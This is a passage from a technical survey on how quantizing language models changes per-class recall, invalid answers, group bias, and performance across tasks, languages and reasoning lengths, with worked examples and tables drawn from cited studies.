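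| Measure | Reference model | Quantized copy |
|---|---|---|
| Benign comments wrongly flagged | 38 | 28 |
| Hateful comments missed | 10 | 20 |
| Accuracy | 95.2% | 95.2% |
| Recall of benign comments | 96.0% | 97.1% |
| Recall of hateful comments | 80.0% | 60.0% |
| Precision of hateful comments | 51.3% | 51.7% |
| Macro-F1 | 0.80 | 0.77 |

The original and quantized models each make 48 mistakes, but the quantized model misses twice as many hateful comments. The precision score does not reflect this difference, and macro-F1 falls by only about 3 points because it averages the lower F1 on hateful comments with an almost unchanged F1 on benign ones.

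As in the earlier example of threats, the common class dominates accuracy. If $\pi_c$ is the share of items that truly belong to class $c$ and $\Delta R_c$ is the change in that class's recall, then

$$\text{change in accuracy} = \sum_c \pi_c\, \Delta R_c = 0.05 \times (-20) + 0.95 \times (+1.05) \approx 0 .$$

A gain of about one point on benign comments offsets a loss of 20 points on hateful ones. A copy that missed every hateful comment but classified benign comments as before would lose only 4 points of overall accuracy.

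McNemar's test on all 1,000 comments would miss the problem too. If the copy's only changes were 10 hateful comments it newly got wrong and 10 benign ones it newly got right, the changes would split evenly. On the hateful comments alone, the split is 10 to 0, which has a p-value of 0.002. A tester who cares about a particular class therefore has to test it separately, and should choose it before seeing the results.

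Someone without the correct labels can still count the changes in each direction, as Kaya did for refusals. In the example, 20 comments moved from "hateful" to "benign" and none moved back. The copy therefore uses the label "hateful" less often, but the counts don't show whether that is an improvement. Here it is an improvement for a researcher who only wants to estimate how common hate speech is, because the true figure is 5% and the copy flags 5.8% of the comments, compared with 7.8% for the reference model.

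### How one label can lose more than another

Let $d$ be the model's score for "hateful" minus its score for "benign", so that the model flags a comment when $d$ is above zero. Quantization changes this difference to

$$d' = d + b + e ,$$

where $b$ is an average shift that applies to all comments and $e$ varies from comment to comment around zero.

If $b$ is zero, most of the labels that change belong to comments with small margins. A class loses more correct labels than the others when many of its correctly labeled items lie close to the boundary. Hateful comments that rely on irony or slang might lie there, while most benign comments are easy to classify. The reference model also caught 40 hateful comments and missed 10, so the copy can lose up to 40 correct labels in that class but gain at most 10.

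If $b$ is -0.5, comments with $d$ between 0 and 0.5 tend to switch to "benign", whether or not they are hateful. Recall of hateful comments falls and recall of benign ones rises, as in the table. This shift could arise because every prompt in a labeling task contains the same instructions and label words, so part of the rounding error may be the same each time.

An average shift has the same effect as a stricter threshold for flagging, and a tester who can see the scores can undo it by flagging comments when $d'$ is above -0.5. To check whether this would help, the tester can calculate the area under the ROC curve, which doesn't depend on the threshold. It is the chance that a random hateful comment gets a higher $d$ than a random benign one. If recall falls while the area stays the same, the threshold has in effect moved. If the area falls too, the copy has become worse at telling the classes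 apart.

The calibration data might also favor some classes. Rahaman, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *Post-Training Quantization of Generative and Discriminative LSTM Text Classifiers*, tested this on LSTMs, an older and much smaller kind of neural network. Their discriminative classifiers go directly from a text to a label. Their generative classifiers calculate how probable the text would be under each label and choose

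$$\hat{y} = \arg\max_y \; p(x \mid y)\, p(y) .$$

Calibrating on data with unbalanced classes made the generative classifiers worse at low bit widths, while the discriminative ones kept their performance. People usually ask a language model for a label given a text, which is closer to the discriminative case, so the result is weak evidence that language models have the same problem. It is still a reason to check the class balance of calibration data.

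### Evidence from labeling tasks

This concern predates large language models. *What Do Compressed Deep Neural Networks Forget?* (Hooker, Courville and colleagues, 2019) examined image classifiers, mainly after pruning, which removes weights instead of rounding them. Overall accuracy changed little, but some classes lost much more accuracy than others. The damage was concentrated in unusual and underrepresented images.

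There is very little direct evidence on whether quantizing a language model affects all labels equally. A limited search, which did not cover social-science journals, found no study that reports the recall of each class before and after quantization, or a confusion matrix (a table of true labels against assigned ones). Most studies report accuracy or an average F1, which provide only indirect evidence about individual labels.

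In *Interpreting the Effects of Quantization on LLMs*, Singh and Sajjad (2025) compared 4-bit and 8-bit copies of five small models with the 16-bit originals. The models had to answer with a single token. Accuracy usually changed by 1 to 4 points, but the 4-bit copy of Llama 2 7B lost 14 points at recognizing toxic comments, and the 8-bit copy of Phi-2 lost 17 points at judging whether film reviews were positive or negative.

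The balance of labels in the two datasets limits how the losses could have been split between them. Half the film reviews are positive and half are negative, so the drop in accuracy is the average of the two classes' drops in recall. Both classes could have lost 17 points, or one could have lost 34 and the other none. Only about a tenth of the comments in the toxicity dataset are toxic. If the random sample of 9,000 kept that proportion, missing every toxic comment would have lowered accuracy by at most about 10 points, so at least part of the 14-point drop must come from harmless comments that the copy labelled toxic or answered with some other word.

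*Quantized large language models in biomedical natural language processing* (Zhan, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) reports macro-F1 on two tasks in which a document can have several labels. HoC contains cancer research abstracts, and LitCovid contains articles about COVID-19.

| Macro-F1 | HoC, full precision | HoC, 8 bits | HoC, 4 bits | LitCovid, full precision | LitCovid, 8 bits | LitCovid, 4 bits |
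|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek LLM 67B | 0.391 | 0.404 | 0.377 | 0.444 | 0.452 | 0.456 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.450 | 0.343 | 0.419 | 0.481 | 0.410 | 0.452 |
| Phi-4 | 0.459 | 0.458 | 0.487 | 0.461 | 0.462 | 0.465 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 0.576 | 0.581 | 0.573 | 0.546 | 0.548 | 0.553 |

Macro-F1 hardly changed for three of the models, and it would probably have fallen if quantization had badly damaged several of their labels. Llama 3.3 lost 0.107 on HoC at 8 bits, but the average doesn't show whether performance fell moderately on every label or collapsed on a few.

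Llama 3.3 lost more at 8 bits than at 4, the opposite of what you would expect from rounding error alone. Singh and Sajjad's largest drop also came from an 8-bit copy. Both studies used the bitsandbytes library, whose 8-bit mode may handle certain models badly. The choice of build matters for labeling too. When Zhan and colleagues tested other quantization methods in the vLLM engine, Qwen2.5 32B scored 0.524 on HoC with GPTQ, 0.403 with FP8 and 0.350 with AWQ.

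The measured effect of 4-bit quantization differs across medical studies. In *Real-world performance of open-source large language models in diabetes diagnosis*, 4-bit quantization lowered average F1 by only 0.004 for one model and 0.003 for another. *The Effect of Quantization on Clinical Benchmarks* (2026) found no measurable loss in five models of 7 to 8 billion weights with 8-bit GPTQ. At 4 bits, the result varied by model, with the largest loss in BioMistral-7B, which had extra training on medical text.

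The largest reported drop comes from emergency-room triage, where the labels are levels of urgency. *From Promising Capabilities to Pervasive Bias* reports that Qwen3-8B's accuracy fell from 68.9% at 16 bits to 43.1% at 4 bits. Quadratic weighted kappa, a measure of agreement that penalizes errors more the further they are from the true level, fell from 0.90 to 0.73. Neither figure shows whether the 4-bit model rated patients as too urgent, which wastes staff time, or not urgent enough, which can delay care for a dying patient.

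Small samples are one obstacle to measuring recall class by class. Suppose a fifth of the labels on hateful comments flip, with gains and losses evenly split. By the formula for equivalence in the previous section, showing that recall changed by less than 5 points takes at least

$$\frac{1.645^2 \times 0.2}{0.05^2} \approx 220$$

hateful comments. If 5% of comments are hateful, a random sample would need about 4,300 comments to contain that many. It is cheaper to collect extra hateful comments on purpose and calculate each class's recall separately.

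### A compressed moderation model

Meta's results for a 4-bit moderation classifier come close to showing each label separately. *Llama Guard 3-1B-INT4* (Fedorov, Plawiak and colleagues, 2024) describes a model that labels conversations "safe" or "unsafe" and is small enough to run on a phone. The paper reports F1 and the false-positive rate, which is the share of safe items that the model labels unsafe. Recall for the safe class is 100% minus that rate.

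The two figures together also give the recall of unsafe items, if the class balance is known. Let $\pi$ be the share of unsafe items, $r$ their recall and $f$ the false-positive rate. Putting these into the definition of F1 gives

$$F_1 = \frac{2\pi r}{\pi r + (1-\pi) f + \pi}, \qquad \text{so} \qquad r = \frac{F_1\,[\pi + (1-\pi) f]}{\pi\,(2 - F_1)} .$$

The last two columns of the table assume equal numbers of safe and unsafe items, because Meta's test set is internal and the paper doesn't give the proportion of each.

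| Language | F1, 16-bit model | F1, 4-bit model | False positives, 16-bit | False positives, 4-bit | Implied recall of unsafe, 16-bit | Implied recall of unsafe, 4-bit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 0.899 | 0.904 | 9.0% | 8.4% | 89% | 89% |
| German | 0.851 | 0.847 | 6.0% | 13.5% | 79% | 83% |
| Vietnamese | 0.819 | 0.825 | 9.9% | 13.0% | 76% | 79% |
| French | 0.939 | 0.873 | 1.2% | 7.2% | 90% | 83% |

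In German, F1 barely changes, but the smaller model wrongly flags more than twice as many safe items. It also catches more unsafe items, unless nearly all the test items are unsafe. This pattern is consistent with a shift toward flagging, the opposite direction from the invented example. In French, the smaller model is worse on both labels.

The paper's introduction says that the compressed model has a better F1 and false-positive rate in English and in five of eight other languages, but its results show a lower false-positive rate only in English. The rate is the same in Italian and Spanish and higher in the other six.

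These differences can't be attributed to quantization alone, because Meta also removed a quarter of the model's layers, narrowed the rest, and trained it to imitate a larger moderation model. The two versions are separate products built from the same base model. The results are better evidence that F1 can hide a change in one label than of what 4-bit rounding does.

### Answers without a usable label

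Meta also cut the compressed model's output vocabulary to 20 tokens, including "safe", "unsafe" and the category numbers, so it has little opportunity to write anything else. A general-purpose model that generates its answer can write any text, and quantization may cause it to stop following the required format. If $v$ is the share of answers that contain a readable label and $a$ is the accuracy among those, then the accuracy over all items is

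$$A = v \times a .$$

In *Attestable Audits*, Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025) tested Llama 3.1 8B on 500 MMLU questions and told it to reply with only a letter from A to D. In one run, a 4-bit copy scored 51.4% over all answers and 57.4% over the readable ones, so about a tenth of its answers contained no readable letter.

They then compared precisions with the same prompts and settings. The 8-bit and 4-bit copies gave nearly the same share of readable answers, and their accuracy on those answers was 57.5% and 56.2%. The 2-bit copy lost accuracy mostly because it gave more invalid answers, so it may have kept more knowledge than its score suggests. But accuracy on readable answers can also overstate a model's ability, since a model damaged by quantization may fail to follow the answer format on the hardest questions.

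Unreadable answers can affect one class more than the others. A chat model might label a benign comment as asked but refuse to label a hateful one, or lecture the user instead. Suppose 50 of 1,000 comments are hateful, and the reference model catches 40 of them. Another quantized copy gives the same labels, except that it gives no readable label for 12 of those 40. If the tester counts the 12 as misses, recall falls from 80% to 56%. If the tester leaves them out, recall is 28 out of 38, or 74%. A moderation team that sends unreadable cases to a human reviewer would still catch all 40.

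A quantized model's invalid answers should be compared with those of the full-precision model. Across Zhan and colleagues' biomedical tasks, 11.3% of answers were invalid at full precision, 13.9% at 8 bits and 12.0% at 4 bits, so most of the invalid answers had nothing to do with quantization. However, two medical models with 70 billion weights deteriorated at 8 bits and sometimes produced repetitive nonsense. Zhan and colleagues attribute the models' lower scores to poorer instruction-following and not simply to lost medical knowledge.

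Reporting only the share of unsafe responses would have ranked a broken copy of Gemma 7B as the safest in *Preserving Fairness and Safety in Quantized LLMs Through Critical Weight Protection* (2026), which sorts responses into safe, unsafe and invalid. At full precision, 6.9% of the model's responses were unsafe. With SmoothQuant, none were, because 99.8% were invalid. Copies made with AWQ, GPTQ and FP8 had almost no invalid responses, so the fault was specific to the SmoothQuant copy.

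### Tracking which labels gain

The shares of all labels add up to 100%, so if one label's share falls, at least one other's must rise. *QuantiBias* (Ferrara, 2026) applies this to free-form writing. Ferrara gave models 160 article openings that express a stereotype, asked them to continue each article five times, and had a judge model label the results. A continuation labeled a rebuttal challenges, corrects or declines the stereotype, and one labeled an endorsement asserts it. Here the judge labels what the quantized model wrote, whereas in a classification task the quantized model assigns the labels itself, but changes in label shares can be tracked the same way in both.

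For builds of Qwen3.6 27B and Gemma 4 31B with at least 4.0 bits per weight, changes in the share of rebuttals ranged from a fall of 1.1 points to a rise of 4.4 points. The share fell steeply in all four builds with 2.8 bits or fewer.

| Build | Bits per weight | Change in rebuttals (points) | Change in endorsements (points) | Share of echoes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6 27B | 2.79 | -24.8 | -0.1 | 26% |
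| Qwen3.6 27B | 2.27 | -53.7 | +0.3 | 53% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 2.22 | -27.6 | +16.9 | at most 6% |
| Bonsai 27B | 1.13 | -28.4 | +20.4 | at most 6% |

Three of the builds lost a similar share of rebuttals, but for different reasons. The 2.79-bit Qwen build often stopped writing, and among the answers that continued the article, its share of rebuttals fell by only 3.0 points. Gemma and Bonsai, PrismML's 1-bit model, kept writing and endorsed the stereotype more often. Bonsai's additional training may explain part of its change.

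The judge can also introduce errors. Before Ferrara added a rule for echoes, the main judge, Claude, labeled 134 of them as endorsements because it treated the repeated opening as the model's own opinion. A second judge, Gemini, agreed closely with Claude on Bonsai but put Gemma's rise in endorsements at only 5.0 points. Ferrara also had a person label 80 answers, and that person agreed with only about 60 to 65% of the judges' rebuttal labels. The finding about echoes is the most secure because they can be identified by counting newly written letters.

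### Labels and the groups mentioned in a text

A quantized model can recognize a label better overall but do worse on texts about a particular group. Suppose that 100 of the 950 benign comments mention a religious minority. The reference model wrongly flags 10 of these and 28 of the other 850. The quantized copy wrongly flags 15 and 13. Its recall of benign comments improves overall, as in the first table, but the share of comments mentioning the minority that it wrongly flags rises from 10% to 15%. To detect this, the tester has to calculate each label's recall separately for each group.

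Hua, Lotfi and Chen (2026), in *Investigating Social Bias Changes in Quantized Large Language Models*, looked for such effects in 50 quantized copies of 10 models. Their results by group come from BBQ, a test with questions about people that can't be answered from the given text. The right response is "unknown", and choosing a person based on a stereotype counts as biased. Averaged over all models, the share of biased answers fell by 1.1% for questions about short people and rose by 1.6% for questions about men.

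Individual copies changed much more, with extremes of -14.1% for short people and +18.6% for men. The paper's introduction places this range "within the same model", but its detailed results show that the first figure comes from a 4-bit copy of Qwen2.5 14B and the second from a 4-bit copy of Qwen2.5 0.5B. Across the quantized copies of Qwen2.5 14B, the changes were -10.3% for short people and +7% for men. The data therefore show opposite effects within one model, but these are about half as far apart as the introduction suggests.

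Chance could also produce large extremes when there are many comparisons. If a group appears in 100 questions and a fifth of its answers flip at random, the net change has a standard deviation of $\sqrt{0.2/100}$, or 4.5 points. Among 1,000 such pairs of group and copy, the largest rise and the largest fall would each typically be about 14 points. The extremes are a good reason to check a particular copy before using it, but they don't show that quantization generally harms men or helps short people. Hua and colleagues found that significant changes in bias were centered on zero.

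Marcuzzi, Ning and colleagues (2025), in *How Quantization Shapes Bias in Large Language Models*, found more uniform effects. They applied seven quantization settings to four models and mostly saw similar changes across groups defined by gender, race and religion. In WinoBias, which tests whether a model links a pronoun to the right person, the gap in accuracy between men and women usually changed by less than 3 points. But quantization lowered accuracy more on sentences that contradict a stereotype, such as those with a female doctor, than on sentences that fit one.

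The two studies are compatible because Marcuzzi and colleagues mostly describe broad patterns, whereas Hua and colleagues also search for the groups and copies that changed most. Marcuzzi and colleagues also found exceptions in BBQ and in tasks where the model writes out a decision. Quantization made missing answers more common, but they removed empty answers and refusals before calculating their scores, so their results describe only the cases in which the model answered.

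One of those decision tasks is a real classification problem, in which the model says whether a person earns a high income. The test measures the demographic parity difference,

$$\left|\, P(\text{yes} \mid \text{man}) - P(\text{yes} \mid \text{woman}) \,\right| ,$$

which for Llama 3.1 8B was 6.1 points before quantization. It rose to 13.8 with 8-bit GPTQ and fell to 0.2 with 4-bit GPTQ. The 4-bit copy looks almost perfectly fair, but a model that answers "no" for everyone also has a difference of zero. So does a model that has lost the label "yes" through rounding. To rule this out, a tester needs the recall of both labels for both genders. The test has only 200 prompts, so the four combinations contain 50 people each on average, and a single changed answer in a group of 50 moves its recall by 2 points.

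## Which tasks, languages and output lengths are affected most

A quantized build can match the original model on one benchmark and fall nine points behind it on another. In *Which Quantization Should I Use?*, Kurt (2026) converted Llama 3.1 8B into 13 llama.cpp builds, with nominal precisions from 8 bits down to 3, and ran them and the 16-bit original on five benchmarks. HellaSwag (on how a short scene continues), TruthfulQA and MMLU are multiple choice, while IFEval and GSM8K require the model to write its answer. The table shows eight of the 14 versions.

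| Build | HellaSwag | TruthfulQA | MMLU | IFEval | GSM8K | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16-bit original | 72.5 | 54.8 | 63.5 | 78.9 | 77.6 | 7.32 |
| Q8_0 | 72.5 | 54.8 | 63.4 | 78.8 | 77.5 | 7.33 |
| Q5_0 | 72.6 | 54.6 | 63.2 | 80.1 | 79.1 | 7.43 |
| Q5_K_S | 72.7 | 53.9 | 63.4 | 79.5 | 75.7 | 7.43 |
| Q4_K_M | 72.4 | 54.5 | 62.4 | 79.1 | 77.4 | 7.56 |
| Q4_0 | 71.9 | 52.7 | 62.2 | 77.5 | 75.7 | 7.74 |
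| Q3_K_M | 73.4 | 54.6 | 62.0 | 77.2 | 73.2 | 7.96 |
| Q3_K_S | 71.9 | 54.1 | 59.3 | 73.9 | 68.3 | 8.96 |

HellaSwag scores stayed within about a point of the original model's for all 13 builds, while IFEval ranged from 73.9 to 80.3 and GSM8K from 68.3 to 79.1. Q3_K_S, the smallest build, accounts for most of the loss. Among the other builds, the largest losses are 4.5 points on GSM8K, 1.7 on IFEval and 1.5 on MMLU. Judging by file size, the "3-bit" builds average 3.6 to 4.3 bits per weight, so a true 3-bit build might lose more.

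Kurt concludes that perplexity alone can't identify the better build, because Q5_0 and Q5_K_S have the same perplexity but differ by 3.4 points on GSM8K. This pair is weak evidence, because each GSM8K score has a standard error of more than a point, and among the many possible pairs of 13 builds, some could differ this much by chance. The findings of Dutta and colleagues on perplexity support the conclusion better.

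Quantization changed the format of the model's answers far more than its arithmetic. The GSM8K scores in the table come from a flexible rule that looks for the final number anywhere in the model's text, while a strict rule accepts the number only in the expected format. The original model scored 24.6% under the strict rule, Q5_0 scored 37.7% and Q3_K_M scored 9.9%. A tester who saw only these strict scores would conclude that 5-bit rounding had greatly improved the model's arithmetic and that 3-bit rounding had made it much worse.

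The effect of quantization on scores varies more between tasks at lower precision. Zhao, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Quantitative Analysis of Performance Drop in DeepSeek Model Quantization*, compared DeepSeek-V3 in FP8, its released precision, with several lower-precision versions made with llama.cpp. Their benchmarks included MBPP, which consists of simple programming problems, LiveCodeBench, which has harder ones, and C-Eval, which consists of Chinese exam questions.

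| Test | FP8 | 4-bit | 2-bit | Recovery at 2 bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 38.3 | 41.7 | 15.4 | 40% |
| LiveCodeBench | 36.2 | 37.4 | 29.1 | 80% |
| GPQA | 52.2 | 52.0 | 43.7 | 84% |
| MATH-500 | 89.9 | 90.6 | 77.3 | 86% |
| MBPP | 87.8 | 87.2 | 81.1 | 92% |
| C-Eval | 83.1 | 82.9 | 77.6 | 93% |
| MMLU | 88.1 | 88.1 | 84.3 | 96% |

The 4-bit build showed no clear loss on any test. The 2-bit build lost more than half its score on competition mathematics but only 4% on MMLU. The FP8 model ran on Tencent's hosted service, so its set-up was different, but the 4-bit scores suggest that this had little effect.

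Quantization can lower scores by different amounts even on tests of the same type. In a later version of DeepSeek-V3, the same 2-bit format lowered scores by 16.0 points on C-Eval and 4.6 on CMMLU, although both consist of multiple-choice questions in Chinese.

### Errors in long answers, and recovery from them

A model makes thousands of choices when it writes out its reasoning, compared with one when it picks an option from a list. It therefore has more chances to make a mistake, but it can also correct mistakes along the way.

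A simple calculation shows how much correction matters. Suppose that at each step, reasoning that is on track goes wrong with probability $e$, and reasoning that has gone wrong gets back on track with probability $r$. If $p_t$ is the chance of being on track after $t$ steps, then

$$p_{t+1} = (1-e)\,p_t + r\,(1-p_t), \qquad\text{which settles at}\qquad p = \frac{r}{r+e} .$$

If each step has a 1% chance of going wrong ($e = 0.01$) and the model never recovers, only 13% of 200-step answers would be on track at the end. With a 9% chance of recovering at each step ($r = 0.09$), 90% would be. If quantization doubles $e$ to 0.02, these shares fall to 2% without recovery and 82% with it. If quantization also halves $r$, the 82% falls to 69%. Real mistakes are not independent, but the example shows why long answers need not fail even when single steps become less reliable.

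Some evidence suggests that low precision affects both probabilities. Alimaskina and colleagues cite earlier work in which low-bit models tended to keep the overall idea of a solution but made more local mistakes. It also found that quantized models gained less from extended reasoning than full-precision models did.

Short outputs, such as calls to software tools, can also be fragile. *Small Reasoning Models are Instruction Followers in Function Calling* (2026) tests whether small models can write these calls correctly. With its reasoning mode off, Qwen3-0.6B's score fell from 62.3% to 16.8% after quantization. The paper reports that models that reason first held up better. One wrong name or bracket makes a call fail, and a model that writes the call immediately has no chance to correct itself.

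### Reasoning benchmarks and difficulty

Liu, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Quantization Hurts Reasoning?*, tested models of 1.5 to 70 billion weights trained on DeepSeek-R1's outputs, as well as QwQ-32B, which learned to reason mainly through reinforcement learning. They called quantization lossless if it lowered scores by at most 1 point and risky if it lowered them by 3 or more. Quantizing weights and activations to 8 bits was lossless. Quantizing only the weights to 4 bits was nearly lossless with the best method, although the smallest model lost 1.4 points. Three-bit weights were risky. Quantization lowered QwQ-32B's scores more than those of the models trained on DeepSeek-R1's outputs.

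They also found that models could lose up to four times as much on harder tests as on easier ones. How well this holds depends on the model's original score and on whether losses are measured in points or as a share of that score. *Quantized Reasoning Models Think They Need to Think Longer* (Lotfi, Kirichenko and colleagues, 2026) gives figures for two of the same models with 3-bit AWQ weights. The mathematics tests below are ordered from easy to hard.

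| Model and precision | GSM8K | MATH-500 | AIME |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, 16-bit | 84.2 | 85.6 | 24.4 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, 3-bit | 63.5 | 47.0 | 4.4 |
| Recovery | 75% | 55% | 18% |
| QwQ-32B, 16-bit | 95.7 | 97.2 | 76.7 |
| QwQ-32B, 3-bit | 95.9 | 96.0 | 60.0 |
| Recovery | 100% | 99% | 78% |

QwQ-32B lost nearly all of its points on AIME, the hardest test. The small model lost the most points on the test of middle difficulty. It lost about as many on AIME as on GSM8K, the easiest test, because it scored only 24 on AIME before quantization. Both models still kept a steadily smaller share of their original scores as the tests got harder.

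The difficulty of a multiple-choice subject doesn't reliably predict how much accuracy a model loses when quantized. The science and mathematics part of MMLU was the hardest for Kurt's original model, at 50.7%, but the Q3_K_S version lost only 0.4 points there, compared with 6.5 in the humanities. Soualhi (2026), in *The Multilingual Quantization Tax*, found the opposite pattern in four small Gemma and Qwen models at 4 bits, which lost about 7.5 points in chemistry and physics and 3.7 in law and psychology. Soualhi's test has ten options per question instead of four, and the models are newer, so either could explain the difference.

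### Longer outputs

Lotfi and colleagues also measured how much reasoning the models wrote. The table shows R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B's results on MATH-500 and its average results across five tests of mathematics, coding and science. The FlatQuant method reshapes weights and activations so that they round more accurately.

| Version | MATH-500 accuracy | Tokens | Average accuracy | Tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
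| 16-bit | 85.6% | 5,200 | 48.5% | 11,200 |
| 4-bit weights, activations and cache (FlatQuant) | 66.4% | 8,000 | 38.2% | 15,000 |
| 3-bit weights (GPTQ) | 71.6% | 6,800 | 37.8% | 15,000 |
| 3-bit weights (AWQ) | 47.0% | 23,400 | 29.0% | 28,000 |

When only the weights were in 4 bits, accuracy and output length stayed close to the 16-bit model's. The accuracy result agrees with the 1.4-point loss that Liu and colleagues found for the same model. They state in their abstract that quantized models do not write longer outputs, which seems to contradict the table, but in their detailed findings they limit this claim to quantized models that lose little accuracy. They too saw longer outputs at very low precision, particularly in small models.

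Outputs don't always get much longer when accuracy falls. With 3-bit AWQ weights, R1-Distill-Llama-8B lost 14.5 points on average, but its reasoning grew only from 9,600 to 10,100 tokens. The GPTQ version of the 14-billion-weight Qwen model lost 5.2 points and produced slightly shorter outputs than the original. Across 28 combinations of model and method, the rank correlation between lost accuracy and added length was fairly strong, at 0.73, so longer outputs often accompany lost accuracy but don't reliably show how much was lost.

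A limit on output length can hide how much longer answers get at lower precision. *Beyond 4 bits* compares 4-bit and 2-bit copies of Qwen3-30B-A3B on 40 problems. Average length rose only from 5,265 tokens at 4 bits to 5,396 at 2 bits, while accuracy fell from 65% to 50%. But 40% of the 2-bit answers reached the token limit, compared with 25% at 4 bits, so many would have been longer without it. Words such as "wait" and "but" became more than twice as common at 2 bits. The "2-bit" file averages 7.23 bits per weight once its lookup tables are included, so these results are weak evidence about small 2-bit files.

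In some of the extra text, models abandon answers that were already right. Lotfi and colleagues had GPT-5 sort the small model's mistakes on MATH-500, after checking that it agreed with human labels more than 95% of the time. The 16-bit model had reached the right answer and then abandoned it in 19 of its 72 mistakes, and the 3-bit AWQ copy had done so in 139 of its 265.

Near-ties between candidate tokens probably explain part of this. The quantized and 16-bit models' token probabilities differed most where the 16-bit model was uncertain, and words that start a new line of reasoning are two to four times as likely to be among the leading candidates there. A small shift in probability can therefore lead the model to write "wait" instead of the next step of the solution.

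To test this explanation, Lotfi and colleagues lowered the scores of 50 such words each time the model chose a token. The AWQ copy's mistakes fell from 265 to 194, and the mistakes in which it had abandoned a right answer fell from 139 to 58. Lowering the scores of 50 random words had little effect. The 71 mistakes avoided are about a third of the 193 that quantization had added, so the model had not lost the ability to solve those problems. The reported improvement may be somewhat overstated, because Lotfi and colleagues used the same tests to choose how much to lower the scores for each copy.

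### Right answers with missing steps

Accuracy also doesn't show whether the written reasoning supports the answer. In *Silent Failures in Quantized LLM Reasoning*, Oladri, Priya and Wu (2026) used a large Llama model to judge 30,000 outputs from five models at 32, 16 and 4 bits. They looked for correct answers whose reasoning was incomplete or couldn't be checked, for example because it gave a percentage without the calculation. No model lost more than 3.1 points of accuracy.

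The paper's results show a decrease in such answers at 4 bits, although its conclusion describes an increase. For Llama 3.2 3B, the share fell from 31.8% at 16 bits to 19.2% at 4 bits. For Llama 3.1 8B, it fell from 29.9% at 32 bits to 13.8% at 16 bits and then stayed there, so 4-bit rounding did not cause the drop. The statistics also look unreliable. Qwen2.5-7B's share fell from 15.9% to 10.6%, which should be clearly significant with 2,000 outputs per precision, but the paper reports a p-value of 0.49.

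The share of Llama 3.2 3B's wrong answers that skipped necessary steps rose from 44% at 32 bits to 78% at 4 bits. A second judge model agreed with about 81% of these labels, which makes this finding only slightly more reliable. One answer that the paper uses as an example of an error, 150 miles for a car that travels at 60 miles per hour for 2.5 hours, is correct.

The study therefore doesn't establish that quantization produces more right answers from bad reasoning, but it gives researchers a reason to check explanations separately before using them as evidence for a model's labels.

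### Long inputs

Some tasks have short answers but require the model to read a long text. Mekala, Atmakuru and colleagues (2025), in *Does quantization affect models' performance on long-context tasks?*, tested five Llama and Qwen models with five quantization methods, on inputs of up to 128,000 tokens. In the retrieval tests, the model has to find facts hidden in a long text, and in NoCha it has to judge whether claims about a novel are true or false.

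The two 8-bit methods lowered average scores by 0.2 and 0.8 points, although the paper is inconsistent about which figure belongs to FP8 and which to GPTQ. At 4 bits, the average loss was 1.8 points with AWQ, 2.7 with GPTQ and 6.9 with the NF4 format from bitsandbytes. Retrieval losses generally grew with input length. At 128,000 tokens, they reached an average of 23 points across the models for one 4-bit method.

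The effect varies greatly between models, which the averages don't show. On the multilingual retrieval test, NF4 lowered Llama 3.1 70B's accuracy by 59 points but raised Qwen2.5 72B's by 0.6. Mekala and colleagues suggest that rounding errors in how models encode word positions may build up over long texts. That could explain why length matters, but not why NF4 affected two models of similar size so differently.

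NoCha is the closest of these tests to classification. A model gets credit only if it labels both claims in a pair correctly, so guessing gives 25%. The 16-bit models averaged about 30%, which left little room for a loss. The 8-bit GPTQ copy of Llama 3.1 70B still lost 11.1 points, but it showed no similar decline on retrieval. Someone choosing a model to label long documents therefore can't rely on results from short ones, or on retrieval scores alone.

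When the models wrote biographies, quantization lowered factual accuracy most for famous people, by up to 3.7 points. Accuracy for obscure people was already low at 16 bits, so it had less room to fall.

### Languages

*How Does Quantization Affect Multilingual LLMs?* (Marchisio, Dash and colleagues, 2024) tested four models in up to 23 languages. On automatic tests, quantization lowered the largest model's scores by 0.7% in languages with Latin script and 1.9% in others. For the smallest model, the losses were 3.0% and 3.7%. The type of task mattered more than the script. A 4-bit version of a 35-billion-parameter model lost 13.1% of its score on mathematics problems in languages other than English, but only 2.0% on a translated MMLU.

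People who compared written answers found much larger declines than the automatic scores showed. For the largest model at 4 bits, automatic scores fell by 0.3% in French and 1.7% in Japanese, while human ratings fell by 16.6% and 16.0%. The human ratings fell no more in Japanese than in French. The two scales measure different things, because a slightly worse answer can lose a direct comparison almost every time.

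Later studies disagree about the effect of script. In the retrieval tests by Mekala and colleagues, 4-bit methods lowered scores by 2.1 to 4.6 points in English. NF4 lowered them by 14 points in other widely used languages and by 8.4 in languages with little training data. GPTQ reduced scores slightly more for non-Latin scripts and NF4 reduced them more for Latin ones, so neither group was consistently affected more.

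Soualhi measured the effect of NF4 on multiple-choice questions in eight languages. The four models had their reasoning mode off and had to answer with a single token. The table shows changes in points. It omits Yoruba, on which three of the models scored close to or below chance.

| Model | English | Chinese | Russian | Japanese | Arabic | Hindi | Swahili |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 E2B | -4.9 | -0.1 | -6.7 | -5.0 | -0.7 | -4.3 | -5.5 |
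| Gemma 4 E4B | -4.3 | -4.1 | -5.6 | -5.8 | -11.4 | -3.9 | -7.1 |
| Qwen 3.5 2B | -5.4 | -8.5 | -16.1 | -7.5 | -7.5 | below chance | -9.9 |
| Qwen 3.5 4B | +0.2 | -3.6 | +1.6 | -3.9 | -2.7 | below chance | -7.0 |

Soualhi attributes the pattern to each model family's vocabulary and training data. But losses also differ between models in the same family. The larger Gemma lost 11.4 points in Arabic and the smaller one only 0.7, while Qwen's large loss in Russian disappears in the larger model. Swahili is the only language in the table with a loss of at least 5 points in all four models, and it uses the Latin alphabet. A shortage of training data therefore fits these results better than script does.

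Some models gave invalid answers even when the answer was a single token. Qwen 3.5 2B fell from 23.6% to 7.5% in Russian, below the 10% expected from guessing. In Soualhi's logs, models with such scores wrote tokens that were not among the options. Part of the loss therefore comes from the answer format, and comparing the probabilities of the ten options directly might have shown a smaller loss.

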